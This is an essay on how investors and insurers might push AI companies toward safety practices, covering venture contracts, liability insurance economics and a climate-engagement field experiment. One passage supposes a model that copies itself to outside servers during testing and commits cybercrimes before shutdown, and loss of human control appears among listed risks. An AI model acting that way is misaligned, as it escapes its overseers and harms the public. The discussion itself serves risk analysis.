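# Investors and Insurers as a Channel for AI Safety Practices

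## How investors and insurers can set conditions for AI companies

Investors supply AI companies with capital, insurers protect them against losses, and both can attach conditions. A fund may refuse to invest until a company explains how it tests its products. An insurer may refuse a policy, or charge more for it, until the company adds a safeguard. Some researchers, investors and insurers see these conditions as a way to spread safety practices, the steps an AI company takes to find, reduce or report serious harm from its systems, such as testing a model before release. They hope the conditions will take effect sooner than legislation and reach companies in countries without such laws.

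The idea of setting conditions on companies is older in insurance than in investing. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurance can reduce harm below the level that markets, liability and self-interest would produce alone, despite moral hazard (the fall in care that follows when someone else bears the loss). Proponents point to insurers who audit their clients and pay for safety research. Critics point to insurers who underprice risk to win market share, or who teach clients to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard for AI agents and stands to gain if insurers take up this role. On the investors' side, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that without credible outside audits, careful developers bear higher costs while careless ones make similar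 claims more cheaply, so investors cannot reward the careful ones.

Much of the evidence concerns questions that investors ask or risks that companies disclose, and neither means that a company has changed what it does. An AI developer can answer a questionnaire truthfully and list many dangers in its annual report without changing its testing.

### What each actor can withhold

Limited partners (LPs) are the pension funds, endowments and other institutions whose money a venture fund invests. They almost never deal with an AI company directly, but they can refuse to commit money to a fund when its managers are raising it, typically every few years. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network supported by the United Nations, publishes a questionnaire for LPs to use at that stage, and warns them to weigh each extra question against the reporting burden. Pandian and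 Dunbar, two PRI staff members, suspect that most checks LPs make on venture funds are light.

Venture funds buy stakes in young private companies, and a company with few other offers can fail if a fund turns it down. Dotan and Pandian, also writing for PRI, say a fund can raise AI ethics in the first screening, in due diligence (the checks before investing), in the internal investment memo, in a clause or side agreement in the term sheet, and later on the company's board agenda. They advise starting early because practices become harder to change as a company grows.

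Once the deal closes, a fund's leverage depends on what it wrote into the contract. Most US venture deals start from model documents published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) covers the information investors may demand and the promises the company must keep after closing. The October 2025 revision also added a template for paying out a round in instalments. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) gives the example of a $10 million round in which the investor pays half at closing and half when the company reaches a revenue, product or regulatory milestone. An investor could in principle make passing a safety test the milestone. Foley & Lardner warns, however, that instalments lead to disputes over who decides whether the company has met the target. A loosely worded safety target would make such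 disputes more likely.

Strategic investors buy a stake for business reasons as well as for the return. In AI the main ones are cloud companies, such as Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI, and Amazon, which invested in Anthropic. They can withhold money at a funding round and, unlike ordinary venture funds, can also withhold computing power or access to customers when a supply contract comes up for renewal. But many of them sell their own AI models, and NVCA advises caution about strategic investors that may compete with the company. A company has good reason to tell a rival as little as possible about its test results, and a rival that asks for a slower release has mixed motives.

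Once a company is listed, public shareholders can vote against management at the annual meeting or sell their shares. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, observes that seven companies heavily involved in AI make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index of large listed companies. A fund that tracks the index cannot credibly threaten to sell them, so it has to rely on its vote and on engagement, the meetings and letters through which shareholders press a company. Shareholders may press for things other than safety. SOC Investment Group, a US shareholder group, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking how much revenue their AI spending brings in. The companies could fully answer that question without changing any safety practice.

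Insurers decide when a company first applies, and again at each yearly renewal, whether to cover it, at what price and on what conditions. Trout's list of their tools also includes deductibles, monitoring during the policy and refusal to pay a claim when the client has broken the policy's terms. Reinsurers, who insure the insurers, can withhold the capacity that lets an insurer write large policies. Brokers, who place a client's business with insurers, don't put up their own money, but they often tell the client what to fix before it applies. The insurer Chubb gives brokers a list of questions to go through with clients, including what evidence of board oversight insurers expect.

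### One start-up, from first round to listing

Suppose a start-up builds an AI agent that answers telephone calls for banks. Before its founders meet an investment fund, the fund's own investors, known as limited partners (LPs), have had a chance to ask what the fund checks. The fund then screens the company, and the fund's lawyers draft warranties, which are statements of fact that the company is liable for if they are false. Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments* reports that the British model subscription agreement now includes full company warranties on AI and its uses. Having to sign such warranties gives founders a reason to examine their system first.

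The same deal leads the start-up to its first insurer, because venture term sheets commonly require directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders personally. Strictly Business Law Blog's *Venture Capital Term Sheet Negotiation* notes that the investor will demand this cover if the company lacks it. The start-up's first bank customer then expects general liability and cyber policies, which Trout calls practically a prerequisite for AI developers that sell to large businesses.

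In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) list what an underwriter might want to know: whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight it has, who is responsible for AI risk and whether that person can explain the safeguards, and what logs exist of tests and incidents. They also concede that a yearly questionnaire works poorly, because policyholders often answer wrongly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, and an AI system may change many times before the next one.

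According to United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal*, the start-up should expect more detailed questions about its use of AI when it renews. Its cover may also become narrower. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes insurers adding AI exclusions to several kinds of policy. An insurer that excludes AI losses has little reason to ask how the company prevents them.

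If the company does well, larger investors join, perhaps including a cloud provider, and early backers begin to press for a public listing. Under the NVCA agreement, holders of a majority of the relevant shares can require the company to register shares for public sale, starting on a date that the template suggests setting three to five years after the deal. Before the listing, banks and lawyers search the company for risks to disclose in the prospectus. After the listing, most of the private contract rights lapse, and many shareholders with one meeting a year replace a few investors with board seats.

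Any single investor tends to have less leverage as an AI company grows. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can usually choose among investors, but insurance is harder for them to find. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI could not buy as much cover as its potential litigation might require, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. If they do, investors' capital would replace insurers' cover, removing any conditions the insurers had attached.

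### How a condition crosses a border

A venture fund that invests abroad can apply its checklist there, and its LPs may be in yet another country. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that the European Investment Fund, France's Bpifrance and the American firm StepStone voiced concern about AI's dangers around the Paris summit of February 2025. Contracts can carry conditions across borders. Under the 2025 NVCA documents, the company and the investor each state that they do not have certain ties to China and other countries of concern, and a US fund must check its own foreign LPs before it can sign. But this condition comes from two US government programmes that took effect in January and April 2025, so the contracts are passing on a legal requirement.

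National security law also limits investors' ability to set safety conditions. One US programme restricts some American investments in Chinese AI or requires notice of them, and investors can't attach conditions to investments they are barred from making. For foreign investment in American companies, the NVCA agreement has optional definitions for limiting what a foreign investor receives, including board seats, observer seats and non-public technical information. An investor would use these same rights to learn how a company handles safety.

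Reinsurers cover insurers on several continents, so a minimum control that a reinsurer required would reach clients in many countries. Trout and colleagues urge reinsurers to set such requirements and industry bodies to issue shared policy wording. The Insurance Services Office drafts forms for US insurers, and the Lloyd's Market Association does so for the London market, which insures risks from all over the world. Shared wording can spread a refusal to cover AI as well as a safety requirement. The Insurance Services Office form available since January 2026 lets insurers exclude losses from generative AI.

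A company that lists its shares abroad gains new shareholders and becomes subject to another country's disclosure rules. Because those rules are law, only the shareholders' demands count as market pressure.

Supplier contracts are probably the most direct route, since they need no coordination among investors. A German bank can ask a Californian supplier for the same insurance certificate or audit it asks of a local one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also account for over 80 per cent of businesses' use of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build on, according to Trout and colleagues. If one of them improves the safeguards in its model, customers in every country receive the improvement.

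### Everyday and catastrophic risks

Investors' guides mostly concern everyday risks. ILPA's *Responsible AI Quick Guide for Asset Owners* (2023), from an association of limited partners, lists bias, data misuse, job loss and environmental damage. Copyright claims are another everyday risk, and they can be expensive. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one suit. Everyday harms like these happen often, and courts know how to handle many of them. Trout thinks insurers already cover most small accidents.

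Catastrophic risks from frontier models include help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system. Insurers use the word "catastrophe" more loosely, for rare losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Trout and colleagues therefore draw a line at $50 billion. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for losses below it, such as those from a fault at one supplier that disables thousands of businesses, and almost no cover for losses above it. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that even the largest companies cannot buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. An insurer with no money at stake in a disaster has no financial reason to set conditions that would prevent it.

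A condition aimed at harms such as bias or privacy leaks may do nothing about catastrophic risks, and vice versa. An audit that finds no racial bias in a hiring tool doesn't show whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Different companies often have to do the work, too. A bank can check its own chatbot for privacy leaks, but only a handful of developers can change how a frontier model responds to a request for a weapon. Some tests are useful for both kinds of risk, such as trying to trick a refund bot or a frontier model into breaking its rules. But a claim that a bias clause puts pressure on companies to reduce catastrophic risk needs evidence of the connection.

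Investors' remarks suggest that the gap is wide. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked market professionals about the danger two months before Anthropic's share offering. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, said that the end of civilisation does not usually come up in meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far more about operational or security failures. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the focus was on revenue. According to the article, extreme risk may even favour AI companies, because governments and businesses must then spend on AI to defend themselves. This evidence comes from a few interviews, and one investor told Peck that opinion was "all over the map".

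### Four links to test

The claim that investors and insurers can spread safety practices before the law requires them depends on four smaller claims, all of which must be true.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks for the condition | Signed contracts, application forms or refused deals that name a safety practice | Guides and model clauses that few people use; questions that stop at revenue |
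| The company changes | A new test, audit or control that follows the condition and that similar companies without the condition lack | Answers drawn from existing papers; money or cover from someone who asks for less |
| The change crosses borders | One practice across all the company's markets, or foreign companies that adopt it for the same investor or insurer | A practice confined to one market; foreign rivals whose local backers ask for nothing |
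| All this precedes law | A practice older than the statute and the bill behind it | A condition that restates a rule in force or on its way |

Investors and insurers ask for changes only when they see a problem. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of the Lloyd's market in which nearly half of the respondents, almost all of them underwriters, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and underwriters may have picked the better clients, but the gap suggests that some insurers are not questioning their clients closely.

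That same habit of picking good clients makes it hard to prove that conditions change how companies behave. If insured companies turn out to be safer than uninsured ones, the insurers may have turned the dangerous ones away. Careful founders may likewise seek out investors who care about safety. A good study would follow the same company before and after a condition took effect, or compare companies that differ in little else. To show that conditions carry safety practices across borders, it would also have to rule out the influence of foreign law, since EU rules often spread abroad on their own (the Brussels effect).

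Investors read draft laws, so a demand they make before a law passes may still be a response to it. Dotan and Pandian, writing before the EU passed its AI Act, suggested that funds grade start-ups by the risk categories in the proposal. A fund that followed this advice would have acted before the law passed, but because of it. The sequence is clearer in electrical safety. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that insurers founded in 1894 and no longer fund, issued a standard in late 1996 for arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that help prevent electrical fires. The US National Electrical Code, which private experts write and public authorities enforce, required the devices in 1999. Applying the same test to AI requires knowing when an investor or insurer first demanded each practice and when a legislature first proposed it.

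## What economic theory predicts

An investor who dislikes what a company does can sell its shares or refuse to buy them, which economists call exit. The alternative, called voice, is to hold the shares and use the votes and meetings that come with them. Most models of exit and voice concern pollution. They apply to AI safety to the extent that it resembles pollution, in that the company takes the profit while other people bear much of the harm.

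### Exit and the cost of capital

When a shareholder sells, the company loses no money, because another investor has bought the shares. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways the sale could still affect the company. The new owner might press the company harder than the old one did, but that is unlikely if the old owner sold for ethical reasons. Or the sale might lower the share price. The return the company must offer new investors, called its cost of capital, would then rise, and the company would drop projects that earned less than that.

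To estimate the second effect, they compare two versions of the same market. In one, all investors are alike. In the other, some investors refuse to hold "dirty" companies, and everyone else has to hold more of them. In a 2023 presentation of the work, they calculate how much extra return dirty companies must then offer, relative to clean ones. It is approximately

MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

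MRP is the market risk premium, the return investors expect from shares above that of a safe asset. V is the fraction of the market's value made up by dirty companies. γ is the fraction of all wealth held by the refusers, so γ/(1 − γ) is the ratio of their wealth to that of the investors who must hold the shares they refuse. ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. When ρ is close to 1, an investor can swap clean shares for dirty ones at almost no extra risk, and so needs only a tiny discount to do it.

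Berk and van Binsbergen use a market risk premium of 6 per cent and a correlation of 0.93 between the returns of dirty companies and the rest of the market. They estimate that dirty companies make up 27 per cent of the US market and that investors who refuse to hold them have 2 per cent of the money. Dirty companies would then have to offer an extra return of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 per cent, so one that raised $1 billion would pay about $44,000 a year more. With the highest estimate of socially conscious money, 33 per cent, the extra return is still only about 11 basis points. They think the refusers would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. When a company joined an FTSE index of socially responsible companies, its share price rose by about 0.24 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance.

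Suppose investors with 2 per cent of the money refused to hold the seven AI-heavy companies that make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, and those shares had a correlation of 0.8 with the rest. By the same formula, the companies' cost of capital would rise by roughly 0.9 basis points. The full version of the formula allows for AI shares being more volatile than the market. If they were one and a half times as volatile, the rise would be about 2 basis points, or $2 million a year on $10 billion of new capital, which is hardly a reason to delay a release.

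All of this applies to listed shares, which anyone can buy. A start-up raises new money directly, so a fund that refuses to invest withholds cash from it. But Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to fund any profitable project. In their view, an investor achieves more by funding useful projects that would lose money and that nobody else would fund.

An effective boycott might even make a company less careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may spend more on precautions than is efficient. A firm that mainly fears running out of money cuts precautions, because spending on them brings bankruptcy closer. By raising the cost of capital, a boycott would push a loss-making AI start-up towards the second situation.

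### When voice works better than exit

*Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) models a population in which some people care, at least a little, about everyone's welfare. If 10 per cent of investors sell their shares in polluting companies, fewer than 10 per cent of the companies clean up, because the lower share price attracts buyers who don't care. Each investor must also decide whether selling is worth the personal cost. At the levels of concern found in experiments, nobody sells unless the pollution is extremely harmful.

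Voice takes the form of a vote in the model, and each shareholder votes as if hers were the deciding one. She weighs her own loss against the benefit to society, and supports the cleaner option if

λ × B > s × C

Here C is what the option costs the company and s is the fraction of the company the shareholder owns, so she loses s × C. B is the harm avoided minus the cost, and λ is the weight she gives to other people's welfare. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, so B is $400 million. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100. She votes for the safeguard even if λ is only one in a million, because the benefit is then worth $400 to her. A founder with a 20 per cent stake would lose $20 million, and votes for it only if λ is above 5 per cent.

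Small, diversified shareholders therefore have the best incentives in this model, and large shareholders and managers with stock options have worse ones. In the published version, *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Broccardo and colleagues prove that voice leads to the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly responsible, while exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. When most investors are purely selfish, exit does better than voice, though neither generally reaches the best outcome, and exit can leave society worse off.

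The result depends on shareholders being able to influence the company's decisions by voting. Broccardo and colleagues note that this channel, which they call voice, fails where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook, or where the company is private. Many AI companies are private, and a few founders and funds hold large stakes in them. The model predicts that these large owners will resist a costly safeguard. Small shareholders come in only when a company goes public, which is also when most of the private contract rights lapse.

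The voters also need to know what they are voting for. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a "green" fund could study each proposal and attract savers by voting the way they want. That works well for pollution, which a fund can measure. But a fund voting on AI safety would have to judge whether a given test makes a disaster less likely, and specialists disagree about that.

The universal-owner argument leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that investors care about anyone else. A universal owner is an institution, usually a large pension or index fund, that owns shares in almost every listed company. If a fund owns 1 per cent of each company, a $100 million safeguard at one AI company costs it $1 million. If the safeguard spares the other companies in its portfolio $500 million of expected losses, the fund gains $5 million, so it has a financial reason to demand the safeguard even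 though the AI company has none.

The argument counts only harm to companies that the fund owns. If four-fifths of the $500 million fell on households, governments and unlisted businesses, the fund would gain $1 million, only enough to break even. A fund that runs a campaign also pays its full cost, while every other shareholder benefits too. Because AI companies are such a large part of the index, a universal owner could also lose a lot from anything that slows them down.

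### When investors compete for a funding round

In a popular funding round, founders can choose among investors, so a condition that lowers the company's value works like a worse price. Suppose a start-up will be worth $1 billion after the round and can sell 10 per cent of itself for $100 million, which leaves the founders with a stake worth $900 million. If one fund insists on a testing programme that would lower the company's value by $20 million, it has to accept 8.2 per cent instead of 10 to match a rival's offer without that condition. The fund then pays $100 million for shares worth $80 million, so it bears the full cost of its condition.

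If every fund insisted on the same programme, the founders couldn't avoid it by choosing another investor. The funds would then compete on price alone, the stake for $100 million would rise to 10.2 per cent, and the founders would bear the $20 million. A modest clause in the model contracts that most funds use could therefore change more than a demanding clause used by only one fund. But each fund would still be tempted to drop the clause to win a good deal.

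An investor can ask more of founders if it also supplies computing power or makes the only offer. Some conditions cost founders nothing overall, because customers will pay more for a product that has passed safety tests. A sensible founder might have accepted those conditions anyway, so they are the weakest evidence of investors' influence.

### The case for and against regulation by insurance

Insurers compete for customers too, but unlike most investors they have promised to pay for accidents. In the standard theory, that promise creates moral hazard. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurance can also reduce it. Once an insurer has collected the premium, it keeps the money it would have paid out for every loss it prevents, and it often knows more than the client about which precautions work. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge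 less and win business from its rivals.

In a version condensed for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so owners buy fewer transmitters than would be best for everyone. An insurer that covers many cars benefits from this wider deterrence, and insurers often cut premiums by 20 per cent for owners who install one. Ben-Shahar and Logue also prefer discounts to mandates, because a regulator can only require a precaution or not, whereas an insurer can offer a discount for it and let each client decide whether it is worth buying.

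The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who are prominent sceptics, argue that most of what insurers do only offsets the carelessness that insurance causes. A deductible, the part of each loss that the client must pay, makes the client more careful than full cover would, but not more careful than having no insurance would. Trout also credits them with the point that if one insurer spends money on making a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium without having paid for the improvement.

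Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, are even more pessimistic. Each insurer gains in the short run when its own clients have fewer accidents, but without risk, insurers as a group would have nothing to sell. Avraham and Porat mention observers who accuse insurers of trying to slow the arrival of self-driving cars. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this theory.

Neither camp denies that insurers sometimes reduce harm. They disagree about how often it happens.

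### Trout's first step: what could insurance correct?

Trout, who works for an AI insurer and says it did not finance his research, tries to predict when insurance reduces harm. His model starts with an uninsured company, which takes the efficient amount of care when one more dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. If the company already takes that much care, insurance can only make things worse. Trout therefore first looks for reasons the company takes too little care, which he calls distortions, and asks whether an insurer would be free of them.

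The best-known distortion arises when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that an accident could cost more than the company owns. Bankruptcy caps its loss, so it has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. An insurer that charges a premium for the risk makes the company pay for it every year, before any accident happens.

Competition also discourages safety research. The research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can copy the results, so each company is tempted to let the others pay. An insurer that covers several rivals keeps the benefit of research that helps them all. It also benefits from protecting the industry's reputation, since one company's disaster can turn the public against all of them. Trout also expects insurers to be better than young companies at thinking about rare disasters, because start-up founders tend to be overconfident, while regulators make insurers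 hold enough capital to survive very bad years.

If companies neglect safety because they are racing for customers, a premium that exactly matches the risk doesn't change the choice they face. Trout thinks insurers can at best set a minimum standard in that case, through inspections and safety codes.

Trout finds little for insurance to correct in everyday product failures. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, and a company that fixes the problem wins business. Customers have no similar way to reward a company for making a catastrophe less likely, especially one that would mainly hurt other people. He gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. He concludes that insurance has the most potential for rare, severe accidents that harm people other than the customers.

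Part of his evidence that developers neglect these accidents is a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But the survey does not measure what developers spend on safety. His reports of companies that rushed safety tests, or ran them after release, are more direct evidence of neglect.

Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full, was not the main problem at frontier developers. He judged that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could easily survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurance would cover, but that several start-ups probably could not. He used valuations from early 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic has grown enormously since, so his doubts about its ability to pay now look out of date. A much larger accident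 could still bankrupt any of these companies.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cause $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. Society should want the safeguard, since it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, five times what it costs.

Without insurance, the firm can lose no more than its $10 billion. Halving the probability saves it an expected 0.5 per cent of that, or $50 million, so it declines the safeguard. The table shows what happens with different kinds of cover. "Priced to care" means that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout and falls when the firm buys the safeguard.

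| Cover | Saved on the premium | Saved on the firm's own expected loss | Total saved | Does the firm pay $100m for the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50m | $50m | No |
| $300m, priced to care | $1.5m | $50m | $51.5m | No |
| $20bn, priced to care | $100m | $50m | $150m | Yes |
| Full $100bn, priced to care | $500m | $0 | $500m | Yes |
| Full $100bn, priced on revenue alone | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |

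The last row shows pure moral hazard. The insurer pays for everything and charges the same premium whatever the firm does, so the firm loses even the $50 million incentive it had without insurance. The row above has the same amount of cover but the opposite result, because that insurer can see the safeguard and rewards it.

The size of the policy matters as much as the pricing. At these prices, the firm buys the safeguard only if it has at least $10 billion of cover. A $300 million policy does not change its decision, however carefully the insurer sets the premium.

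The firm would not buy the helpful policies voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to lose $100 million a year, or 1 per cent of its assets. Full cover would cost $1 billion a year, mostly to protect other people. This is why economists who worry about judgment-proof firms usually propose making insurance compulsory.

The example assumes that owners care only about the firm's present assets. Evans and Gilpatric's point about survival changes the result. If bankruptcy would also cost the owners $15 billion in future profits, they have $25 billion at stake. The safeguard is then worth $125 million to them, so they buy it even without insurance. A frontier developer whose owners expect vast profits may be in this position, which supports Trout's view that judgment-proofness is not its main problem. But the same expectation may lead the developer to take risks to stay ahead of its rivals.

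### Why insurance needs liability

The example also assumes that the firm must pay for all the harm it causes. Liability insurance covers only what a client legally owes. Suppose courts would hold the firm responsible for only a tenth of the damage, perhaps because victims could not prove which system had caused it. The expected payout and the discount for the safeguard would both fall to a tenth of their earlier size. Even with full, perfectly priced cover, the firm would save only $50 million, too little for it to adopt the safeguard. If the firm had no liability, there would be no discount.

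Trout accepts that insurers can regulate companies only as far as liability extends. He sees most promise in clear and strict liability rules, under which a company must pay whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, which courts often judge by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer can then save money by helping its client argue well in court or hide embarrassing evidence, without preventing any harm. Researchers have accused cyber insurers of doing this.

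Victims could buy their own insurance, but Ben-Shahar and Logue doubt this would do much for safety. A health insurer does not know which products its customers use and does not charge them more for using dangerous ones, whereas a manufacturer's liability insurer asks how the company designs and inspects its products. Ben-Shahar and Logue therefore prefer strict liability for product injuries to a rule that leaves consumers to rely on their own insurance.

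Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin make a broader case for market pressure in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), arguing that standardised disclosures about AI would help insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence turn AI risk into financial risk. They do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. Disclosure would solve one problem in the worked example, because an insurer can't reward a safeguard it can't see. But a fully informed investor or insurer will still ignore a harm that costs the company nothing, so disclosure can't replace liability.

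### Trout's second step: will insurers make the effort?

Even where insurance could correct a distortion, insurers may not make the effort. Trout's second step is to consider how the client, the risk, the insurer and the market affect that effort.

Insurers pay more attention to large companies than to small ones, because one inspection can protect a big policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive a disproportionate share of that attention. A small business that buys standard cover for its chatbot will probably fill in a form rather than be inspected.

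When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can sell limited cover, wait for claims and adjust its prices. It can't wait for data on a disaster that might bankrupt it, so it either studies the risk beforehand or, more often, refuses to cover it. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for routine pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm.

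Unforeseen risks are a weak point for insurers. They did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long lockdowns of the Covid pandemic, and paid heavily for both. Trout replies that markets and governments did not foresee them either.

Trout favours mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, and specialists that cover a single industry. A mutual's members gain directly from fewer accidents and can put pressure on careless fellow members. Abraham and Schwarcz, who are sceptical of most insurers, agree that specialists can be effective. Trout argues that a monopoly can also help, because no rival can poach a client once the insurer has made it safer. But under a negligence rule, a monopolist has a reason to keep industry standards low, because higher standards would make its other clients easier to sue.

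Few studies measure how much insurance increases the care that clients take. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than others and became 30 per cent safer still, which suggests that monitoring can change clients' behaviour.

### Compulsory and mutual insurance

Trout concludes that insurers will not do this for frontier AI unless governments force the market into existence. Of the two compulsory schemes he describes, he rejects the one that would make many AI companies buy modest cover, perhaps $100 million each, for a wide range of harms. Under that scheme, insurers would compete for the business with little research, exclude catastrophes if they could, and spread their attention over too many clients. The largest developers would use captives (insurance companies they own), which have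 no reason to question their owners' view of the risk.

The scheme he recommends would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophic risks, with cover of $2 billion or more. It would ban captives that insure only their parent company and require a strong credit rating. It would also prohibit the usual exclusions, such as those for critical infrastructure and for chemical, biological and nuclear harm.

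Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the state makes ordinary insurers share the risk, probably at a higher price to developers. American nuclear operators have been insured through both arrangements.

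The worked example gives some reason to doubt the $2 billion figure. If the premium equals the expected payout, the safeguard saves the firm $10 million on its premium and $50 million on its own expected loss, which is too little for the firm to buy it. If insurers charged 6 to 10 per cent of the cover and halved the price for a firm with the safeguard, the total saving would be $110 million to $150 million, and the firm would buy it. But an insurer that charges so much because it doesn't understand the risk is unlikely to know that the safeguard justifies halving the price.

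A scheme of this size would therefore have to rely more on conditions of cover than on prices. If the law forbids developers to operate uninsured, and the only insurer refuses to cover any developer without the safeguard, a developer must buy the safeguard or stop operating. That could work even with a small policy. The insurer would then resemble a licensing agency, and its power would come from the law that made insurance compulsory.

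## Experiments on investor pressure in sustainable finance

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on whether investor pressure changes an AI company's safety practices. The nearest registered trial, *Corporate Communication with AI-Equipped Investors*, covers 4,049 listed companies in China, but it concerns what managers disclose when they think investors are using AI to process information. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) examines what has led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. It identifies many people who can apply pressure, "with no guaranteed outcomes", but it has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the same companies would have done without that pressure.

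The best substitutes for direct evidence on AI companies come from climate and social investing, where researchers have randomised letters and labels and tracked companies for years. Some of these studies measure commitments, such as a pledge to set an emissions target, and others measure conduct, such as how much a company emits. An AI company would be making a commitment if it published a policy on dangerous capabilities, while its conduct would include holding back a model that failed its tests.

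### A letter to 300 companies

Heeb and Kölbel (2024) ran the closest thing to a clean test, a field experiment reported in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*. They worked with an index provider, a firm that compiles lists of shares for funds to track. The provider's climate indices favour companies with a target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit that checks whether planned emissions cuts are in line with the Paris Agreement. Companies that had not committed to setting such a target were due to drop out of the indices from March 2025. Those that had committed but lacked an approved target had until March 2030 to get one.

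The provider wanted to write to the 1,227 companies in its indices that had made no commitment (leaving aside a few that a large investor coalition was already pressing), but it could send only 300 letters. Heeb and Kölbel therefore chose the 300 recipients at random within each country. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to each company's chairperson, explaining the rule and asking for a commitment by the end of the year. A year later, Heeb and Kölbel looked up all 1,227 companies in SBTi's public register.

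| Status after one year | Received the letter (300) | No letter (927) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment only | 51 (17.0%) | 104 (11.2%) |
| Approved target | 12 (4.0%) | 42 (4.5%) |
| Neither | 237 (79.0%) | 781 (84.3%) |

In the first two rows combined, 21.0 per cent of the companies that received the letter had at least committed, against 15.7 per cent of the others, or about 16 extra companies. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.036) but imprecise. The letter raised the chance of a commitment by a third, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 6 to 64 per cent. All of the gain was in commitments, which are promises to submit a target within 24 months. Approved targets were no more common among companies that received the letter, though a year is a short time to develop a target and get SBTi's approval.

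The experiment randomized only the letter. Companies that received none faced the same public exclusion rule, so the experiment measures the effect of pointing out an existing threat, not the effect of the threat itself or of a letter without one. The financial threat was also modest. Funds that directly tracked the indices held a little over $100 million, although institutions with several trillion dollars had licensed the indices. Judging by Berk and van Binsbergen's estimates of what a boycott costs a company, exclusion could hardly have raised any company's cost of capital. My guess is that companies complied to protect their reputations or simply because the request was easy to grant, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

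Heeb and Kölbel tested a request for a commitment that cost little at first, made in a letter from a chief executive and backed by a written rule. They do not know whether a request for an expensive reform would work. The result also does not cover the largest emitters, because the study excluded 63 companies that the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ was already asking for targets. Frontier developers are probably the nearest AI equivalent of those companies.

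A follow-up trial, registered as *Engagement Experiment* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2024), removes the threat of exclusion. A minority shareholder writes to a random 28 of 56 large companies and asks each to set up a board committee on environmental, social and governance matters. With 28 companies in each group, the trial can reliably detect only a very large effect, of roughly 30 percentage points or more.

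### Did the companies emit less?

The newest results from the first letter are in *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (2024, since updated). Kölbel and Heeb find that the letter raised the share of companies with a commitment or an approved target by 6.4 percentage points within two years, and lowered companies' reported emissions by about 18 per cent after four years. They detect no effect on the companies' market value. If the emissions result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that a request from the financial sector can change companies' conduct as well as their promises.

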